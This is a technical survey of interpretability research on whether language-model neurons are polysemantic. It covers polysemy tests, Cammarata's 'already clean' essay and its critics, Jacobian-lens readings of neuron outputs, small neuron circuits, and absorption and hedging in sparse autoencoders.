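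Most researchers explained the mixed neurons by superposition. Bricken and colleagues accepted superposition as a likely cause but argued that removing it would not produce clean neurons. Imagine a network with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time and each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens are equally likely whenever the neuron is off, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to reduce the loss will therefore favor a neuron that fires for two features. When Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which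 rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded to several things.

The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other reasons a neuron can appear to respond to a mixture of features, including that the network represents some features nonlinearly. So even a perfect record of a neuron's inputs would not establish what causes the mixture.

### Thresholds, datasets and what counts as one concept

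The neuron in the ship example responds to one kind of input if we count activations above 5 and two if we count activations above 1. The count can depend on the threshold for real neurons too. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and one for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. In these cases, lowering the threshold adds related inputs, not unrelated ones like Korean text.

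Researchers also disagree about how to set the threshold. Many use a percentile, such as the top 1% of tokens for each neuron. If a neuron fires on only one token in 10,000, its activation is near zero on 99% of the tokens in that sample. If it fires on a fifth of all tokens, the sample leaves out 95% of the tokens it fires on. The alternative is to count activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, but then the result depends on one extreme value. Cammarata is "somewhat against" applying one standard to every neuron and prefers to trust the range that each neuron learned. That seems reasonable for studying a single neuron, but it makes percentages across neurons harder to interpret.

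The choice of dataset can change the answer just as much. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron for anything political will look like a politician neuron. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, so will a neuron for people in general. A neuron that fires on every politician and on much else may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than the researcher had in mind. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues as finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

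In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router determines which tokens each block of neurons receives, so the network itself selects part of the dataset. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens in place of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

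The examples that activate a neuron may be related by the text that comes next. One automated tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated functions. Cammarata examined such cases and found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

### One word with two senses

"Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A neuron that fires for both may be responding to the word, even though it will look polysemantic to anyone who sorts inputs by topic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared words. They used a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, chose 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses, and built sentence pairs that varied the word and the meaning separately.

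| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as lender, twice | "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside |
| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For each pair they compared the MLP activations at the target word. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If neurons mainly tracked meaning, "bank" and "lender" should overlap more than the two senses of "bank". The opposite was true in all nine transformers they tried, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for two words with one meaning. They summarise the gap as

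$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average overlap for one cell of the table. The ratio is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally and 1 when the word accounts for everything. It was 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth.

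Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect is more than a leftover from the model's input, where every occurrence of "bank" starts as the same vector, but their numbers don't clearly support this. They proposed testing whether the ratio inside the network exceeds the ratio for the input vectors, which was between 0.71 and 0.88. GPT-2's values are mostly well below that range. A simpler explanation is that the input vector carries the word's identity, which fades as the model computes the word's sense.

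A neuron that detects a single word with several senses can be mistaken for a polysemantic one. Among inputs that contained such words and activated neurons flagged as polysemantic by a standard score, about 57% of pairs shared a word form. But correcting the score for word detectors removed the label from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. The researchers call this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. Still, word detection can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, or the early neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found responding to unrelated phrases.

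The same problem affects learned dictionaries. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words did not distinguish their senses, and a dictionary four times as large did hardly any better. One such latent, automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", fired on 47.5% of all inputs and for 232 of the words with several senses. The label is certainly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa say that the latent encodes word form, but that is hard to reconcile with its firing on nearly half of all inputs.

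They also tried to show that the distinction matters for GPT-2's predictions by removing matched groups of neurons. Removing neurons selective for one sense raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense. Removing neurons selective for the other sense raised it by 2.62 on sentences with that other sense. But removing random neurons lowered perplexity on the first set of sentences by 0.64, so the 0.55 rise may be noise.

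### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project, published an essay arguing that the field had misread most of its evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The argument begins with the image model.

On this account, the cat and car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The old method of synthesising images had obscured this because InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so maximising the activation added whiskers and fur that had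 little to do with the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the synthetic images to follow the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it. The responses to foxes and fireboat spray are good evidence for the new reading, because nobody would have predicted them from the label "cats and cars".

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that rarely fired together so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, the team traced gradients through the circuit, removed parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether something is symmetrical and facing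 the camera, as cars and dogs both often are in photographs. The signal then continues into separate circuits that classify cars and dogs. This case is stronger because it relies on more than a list of inputs. The original paper showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had appeared interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements from later architectures meant to help deep layers learn, and judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

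In a harsher test, a team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer, so unrelated features should have shared neurons if a shortage of neurons causes sharing. 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but responded more broadly than the originals. One responded to both curves and rings, replacing about ten detectors for curves at particular angles. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the features, but its latents responded several times more broadly than the neurons.

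This result counts against arbitrary packing, but less decisively than it might seem. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also merged correlated features when they ran short of room, and the four-feature example from Bricken and colleagues favours merging without any superposition. A network that has to drop most of its detail will lose least by grouping features that later layers treat similarly. A test to separate the two accounts would ideally use features that are rare, important and unrelated, and a layer full of curve detectors may not have many of those.

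Cammarata explains neurons that respond to several things by "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by detecting one thing, extends to related things, and then extends from those to others. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata first described the idea in a 2021 paper with Goh and colleagues, and has since watched neurons develop this way during training. Even in the original InceptionV1, the neurons that were hardest to interpret turned out to be extending to related things.

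A long enough chain of associations might connect any set of inputs. 雷峰网 illustrates such a chain with a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A capable model could probably invent a story linking even a random list of inputs. Snapshots from training are a better check, because they show the order in which the neuron began responding to each input. The story that a neuron extended from "diy" to "do it yourself", for example, would be wrong if the response to "do it yourself" had appeared first. Another check is to ask judges to link inputs drawn at random from different neurons and measure how often they succeed.

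For finding causes, it matters more whether the kinds of input a neuron responds to are related than whether there is exactly one kind. If they are related, the neuron's strongest activations are a fair guide to its weaker ones, but if they are arbitrary, a good description of its top twenty examples doesn't help predict what else makes it fire.

### The 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate from audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of the poles seem to have one main function, though many also have minor offshoots. Around 7% have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The team found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and little difference between mixture-of-experts models and models that run every neuron on every token.

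DeepTech warns against comparing this estimate with the 1.7% from 2023, since the models, tools and standards all differ. The units also differ, because the new estimate counts poles rather than neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons would have two jobs in total.

Cammarata cautions that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations, with depth and with what one counts as a single thing, and included it largely because early readers felt lost without a number. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. If a sample contained 100 poles, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 92% and 99%. Even a small percentage is a large number of poles in a large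 model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and 2% to 4% of their poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes replies from three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim stretches "readable" too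 far.

As reported, these objections are mostly about how much the finding matters. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could know the main job of most neurons and still have almost no idea how they combine to produce a proof or a lie. Cammarata concedes that the essay is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The objection from inneratom-ai is that larger models need more neurons on each token. This means that a full explanation of any output will be longer, but it doesn't show that any individual neuron is mixed. The same group has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% figure directly. Records of single neurons can't test Linsefors's claim that the crowding is in the residual stream.

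### Firing without a known effect

If the labelling study confirms the estimate, we would know which inputs make most neurons fire. As with any active feature, we still would not know whether the output depends on a neuron's firing.

The description can also be wrong about what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It is as polysemantic in its inputs as the neuron for cats and cars, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. The automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

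## What a single neuron contributes to the output

The "John" neuron fires in unrelated contexts, but it has a single effect, which is to promote the output "John". A language model has to produce "John" in many unrelated places, so a neuron that responds to many different reasons for producing it could be quite useful.

According to Bricken and colleagues, people should be able to describe when a good unit of analysis is active and how changing it affects later layers, and the two descriptions should fit together. Top-activating examples only help describe when a unit is active. For the "John" neuron, the effect on later layers is easier to describe, and it explains when the neuron is active.

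A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, whatever made it fire. If later layers treat the two Johns differently, they must be using other information. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, but that vector can mix unrelated concepts. If $w_{\text{out}}$ were an even mixture of a direction for "John" and a direction for tax law, the neuron would add the same mixture every time it fired. So a fixed output vector isn't enough to show that a neuron has one function, because the vector must also represent one concept.

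A neuron's contribution also depends on the sign of its activation. Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of the "John" neuron in layer 28 is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore subtracts its stored output vector, so anyone who looked up the words that vector promotes would get the neuron's effect backwards.

### Turning an output vector into words

The simplest way to read a vector in the residual stream is the logit lens, which takes the vector's dot product with the stored vector for each token. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this shows which token the model would produce if all the remaining blocks added nothing. This assumption is reasonable for a neuron in the last layer, but for a neuron in layer 10 of 32 it ignores most of the computation.

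Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the later layers into account. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers. They nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how the final vectors at that position and later ones move. For a small nudge the response is approximately linear, so a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. They then average these matrices over positions and over a thousand texts:

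$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read a neuron, a researcher multiplies what it adds by $J_\ell$ and then by $W_U$, the table that holds the stored vector for each token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\,(a\,w_{\text{out}})$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron's output tends to promote, now or later in the text.

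Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the stored vector for "table" is (1, 0) and the one for "John" is (0, 1). If a neuron adds (1, 0) to the stream, the logit lens gives "table" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if later layers turn that vector into (0.2, 0.9) on average, the J-lens gives "table" 0.2 and "John" 0.9, which better predicts the model's output.

Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one text, but it can also hide effects. If later layers turned a neuron's output into +1 for "bank" in half of all texts and −1 in the other half, the average would be zero, although the neuron changed the score every time. The result also depends on which texts are averaged. Elie's *J-space, open models* reports that changing the text changes the measurement, though an AI agent ran most of these experiments with little supervision.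 The Anthropic researchers tried several variants, including one that counts only effects at the current position, and got qualitatively similar results.

The word lists are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable for neurons in roughly the first third of a model. In addition, the standard lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name. Even when a concept has such a name, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) treats the token's direction as a proxy for the concept, and it reports results for longer names separately. A neuron that tracks whether a bracket is open might have an important and consistent effect that no list of words would reveal.

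### How often a neuron adds two concepts

Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less covers cases where these outputs carry two unrelated concepts at once, which is a stricter test than counting features that are active together. If one neuron handled both chess and tax law through a single output vector, it would usually promote both topics whenever either appeared, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part, as they did in the small network that computed absolute values.

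A judge could still miss a second concept because it was unrelated to the text or because the J-lens has no word for it. A neuron could also promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, while still adding only one at a time. This doesn't make a particular output harder to explain, because the sign of the activation is known.

### Moving the output to another layer

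Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work had suggested that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer. If it did, a vector that stands for "John" in layer 28 might stand for something else in layer 12, and comparing neurons in different layers would require translating between them.

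It is plausible that different layers represent a feature the same way, because what layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 25 unless a block in between cancels it. It is simpler for a neuron in layer 26 to detect whether "John" is relevant if every earlier layer represents this the same way.

The result is in slight tension with the motivation for the J-lens, which exists partly because the logit lens fails in earlier layers. Both findings can be right if the shared code is only approximate, since even a modest change in a vector can reorder a list of tens of thousands of tokens. Shone and Dunlap do say "roughly" and "most".

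If a neuron's output vector has a stable meaning, a researcher can also add it at a chosen strength to change what the model does. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions and J-lens word lists. The neurons' output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods, without the labelled examples or learned dictionary that those methods need.

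Even if steering a neuron produces a behavior, the neuron may not be responsible for that behavior when the model runs without steering. The same is true of any feature. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. In 3.9% of all replies, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. But the pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, far more than one neuron would normally add. Most of these neurons may have nothing to do with how the model usually answers the question.

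### Facts with no single neuron behind them

Another reason to doubt that neurons are useful units was that a fact might be spread over many of them. If hundreds of neurons store a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, describing any one of them might explain little about how the model recalls it. Shone and Dunlap traced facts through models and found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make the model get a fact wrong. However, the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and recall runs through several interpretable paths.

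Suppose "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 6 logits, and each of eight neurons adds 1.5 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 4.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing four produces a tie, and removing a fifth changes the answer. An experiment that removed one neuron at a time and checked only the answer would therefore miss all eight contributions. In a real model, backup components may also compensate for a removed neuron.

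Measuring the change in the logit, and not just whether the answer changes, solves part of this problem. The rest of the problem comes from asking which neuron caused the answer, a question that has no good reply in this example. We can instead ask how much each neuron contributed, at least when the contributions simply add up, as they do here.

It is also easy to find a neuron "related" to a well-known fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, these could include neurons for French names, European cities, capitals and the Eiffel Tower. Showing that the traces explain recall requires finding that the neurons that matter to the output are related to the fact much more often than equally active neurons that don't. Switching neurons off helps because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the labels.

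### A few hundred neurons for a narrow choice

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that could carry out a task. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to a singular or a plural verb. Here the verb has to agree with "athlete", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank neurons by estimated effect and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

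The test keeps the chosen neurons, the circuit, as they are and sets all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})}$$

A second measure, completeness, replaces the first term with the result of averaging only the circuit's neurons. For example, suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits, and averaging everything reduces this to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If averaging only the circuit gives 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

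About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons. (The researchers count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the circuits may contain even fewer distinct neurons.)

Previous comparisons had made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders partly because they split an MLP block's output into coordinates, each of which combines contributions from all of the block's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders. It also made circuits built from MLP outputs more faithful, so some of the earlier disadvantage came from the ranking method.

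The 200 neurons in the circuit account for the choice between "is" and "are", but for only a small part of the model's prediction that a verb comes next. All the test sentences of one type have the same structure, so the average activations of the other neurons can still carry the information that a verb is due.

The second case has an intermediate step. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could first work out "Texas", which isn't in the question, and then "Austin". For questions like this, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's output. This is better evidence than a sensible label, because researchers can use the description of a step to predict what will happen when they change it.

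### Leaving out the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs on any text, not just for a single choice. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router sends a token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, which contain 4,096 neurons in total. When they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

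A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage on a few tokens. If the loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. That could be a slight worsening everywhere, or an extra 5.8 on 1% of tokens, which would make the right token about 330 times less likely in those cases. The study gives some reason to worry about this, because Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, in which both factors of a gated neuron are negative. The $\mathrm{Swish}$ function never goes below about −0.28, so these activations tend to be small. A rule that keeps only the largest activations will discard many of them, even though they can matter, as the neuron for "again" showed.

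The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. So the model depends on a small share of its neurons, but a larger one than the 7.8% left after removing 92.2%.

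To see whether this holds elsewhere, inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run every neuron on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger. In Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold.

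| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Average rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 18% |

The last column follows from the others and assumes steady growth within each family. It shows that the families differ, and that Gemma's large total is only partly due to its wide range of sizes. But in every family, the number needed grows more slowly than model size.

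OLMo 7B is about the size of Llama 3.1 8B but needs around 105,000 neurons per token, about 500 times as many as the larger verb circuit. The two studies used very different criteria. The verb circuit only has to get one logit difference right in sentences of a known type, while the neurons that inneratom-ai counted have to preserve the model's predictions on general text. The verb study also set the remaining neurons to their average activations, whereas inneratom-ai set them to zero. The explanation of why a model wrote "is" and not "are" can therefore be short even when a full explanation of what it computed on that token would be very long.

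### Roles and descriptions

A neuron that affects the output may do different things on different inputs. To check for this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Two passages on unrelated topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

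Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The rest had a few. One neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. This fits with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, though the two results come from different models and ways of counting. The number of modes also depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

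A neuron's most common mode may not explain a single output. If the tornado mode accounts for one firing in a thousand, "Colorado" summarizes the neuron very well but is misleading when a tornado set it off. Tracing the connections on that input would reveal the mistake.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions are informative, but this comparison is easy, and a description alone wouldn't be enough to reliably identify activating passages when they are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged would strongly activate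 the neuron.

Another test comes closer to measuring what a neuron causes. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the guesses reversed 73% of the damage that the test could have reversed. Errors on tokens where the neuron makes no difference don't lower this score, so it measures whether the description captures the activations that the model uses. However, the 73% applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that as a neuron's activation gets weaker, the model depends on it less and its description becomes less precise.

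### Other models and other texts

The router's sorting of tokens explained much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other models, and it may also complicate the results from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. inneratom-ai haven't run that check on this model, and the result may differ because its choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed. Dense Llama models have no router, so this concern doesn't apply to the "John" neuron or the circuits for verbs and capitals, which all come from those models.

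*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the broader objection that descriptions that work on ordinary documents may miss what matters most, because people want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt.

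The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that any of the findings fail. But averages over ordinary text can't be used to refute its argument. If a neuron mattered only on one jailbreak in a million documents, removing it would barely change the average loss, and a list of the neuron's modes would probably omit the one involving that jailbreak.

Some of these findings are more likely than others to hold for other texts and models. Because of the architecture, a neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector on any text, including a jailbreak. Later layers could use that vector differently, though, and the J-lens would not show the change because it is an average. Descriptions and modes depend even more on the texts used to find them. The claim that about 8% of neurons are enough has already failed to generalize, since it relied on leaving out the shared expert, and even the largest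 Gemma 3 model needs 21.5%. The evidence for readable outputs is stronger because it comes from more than one team and includes interventions on dense models. It supports using neurons to explain a particular output, as long as their effects are measured on the input that produced it.

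## How learned dictionaries split, merge and hide features that occur together

The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers must choose directions in which to measure its activity. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of candidate directions by training to describe each activation with only a few of them. When two features often occur together, the description that uses the fewest directions may combine them, even if the network represents them separately.

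### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one place in the network for every token. They then train a second, much simpler network on these vectors. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an encoder computes the strength of each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

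On any one token, most of these strengths are zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by the latent's own direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared error measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activation. The sum after it, called the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active latents. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The loss does not measure whether the language model uses a latent or whether a person can understand it.

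Some later designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token, BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold. In all of them, L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model before Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their dictionaries had up to 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. In the largest dictionary, however, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens,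 and the researchers said they had no rigorous way to check whether latents capture what the model computes.

### A latent that stays silent when its feature is present

As a dictionary grows, several latents may divide up the cases that one latent used to cover, which researchers call feature splitting. Latents for algebra and geometry may replace a latent for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple example in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the resulting latents.

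Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction $a$ and the word "short" by a direction $b$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation contains $a$ on most words that start with S, and $a + b$ on "short", because "short" also starts with S.

A dictionary that matched the true features would have one latent for $a$ and one for $b$. On "short", both would have strength 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. But the second latent could instead have the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. With a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, it would reconstruct $a+b$ perfectly by itself, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both solutions reconstruct equally well, so the merged one has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above zero.

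The parent latent must then stay inactive on "short". Its encoder can do this by reading along $a - b$, which gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". This works only because the features form a hierarchy. If $b$ also occurred alone, a dictionary with just these two latents could reconstruct it only by subtracting $a$ from the merged latent, which is impossible because strengths cannot be negative.

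Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs. For these two features, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.27.

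Researchers found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A second latent fires on variants of "short". Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. Setting the second latent to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the second latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

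So a researcher could remove the "starts with S" latent on "short", see no change because the latent was already at zero, and wrongly conclude that the model was not using the first letter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), warns against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

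Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They found more of it in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to have by far the largest effect. It therefore misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

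### A latent that carries part of another feature

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption, with no room for a "short" latent, causes a different problem, which the paper calls hedging. When a feature has no latent of its own, training can mix part of it into the latent of a correlated feature.

The simplest experiment had two perpendicular features and only one latent. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often feature 2 accompanied it.

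| Relation | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Chance when it is absent | What the latent for feature 1 contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | Some of feature 2; a larger penalty did not help |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Some of feature 2 at a penalty weight of 0.001, none at 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | A negative amount of feature 2; a larger penalty did not help |

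These results occur because squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately. In the hierarchy, feature 2 is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 1. If the latent ignores feature 2, its squared error is 1 on that fifth, for an average of 0.2 across the inputs that contain feature 1. If it always adds 0.2 of feature 2, the average falls to $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, a little more than this calculation gives, because its encoder also responded to feature 2.

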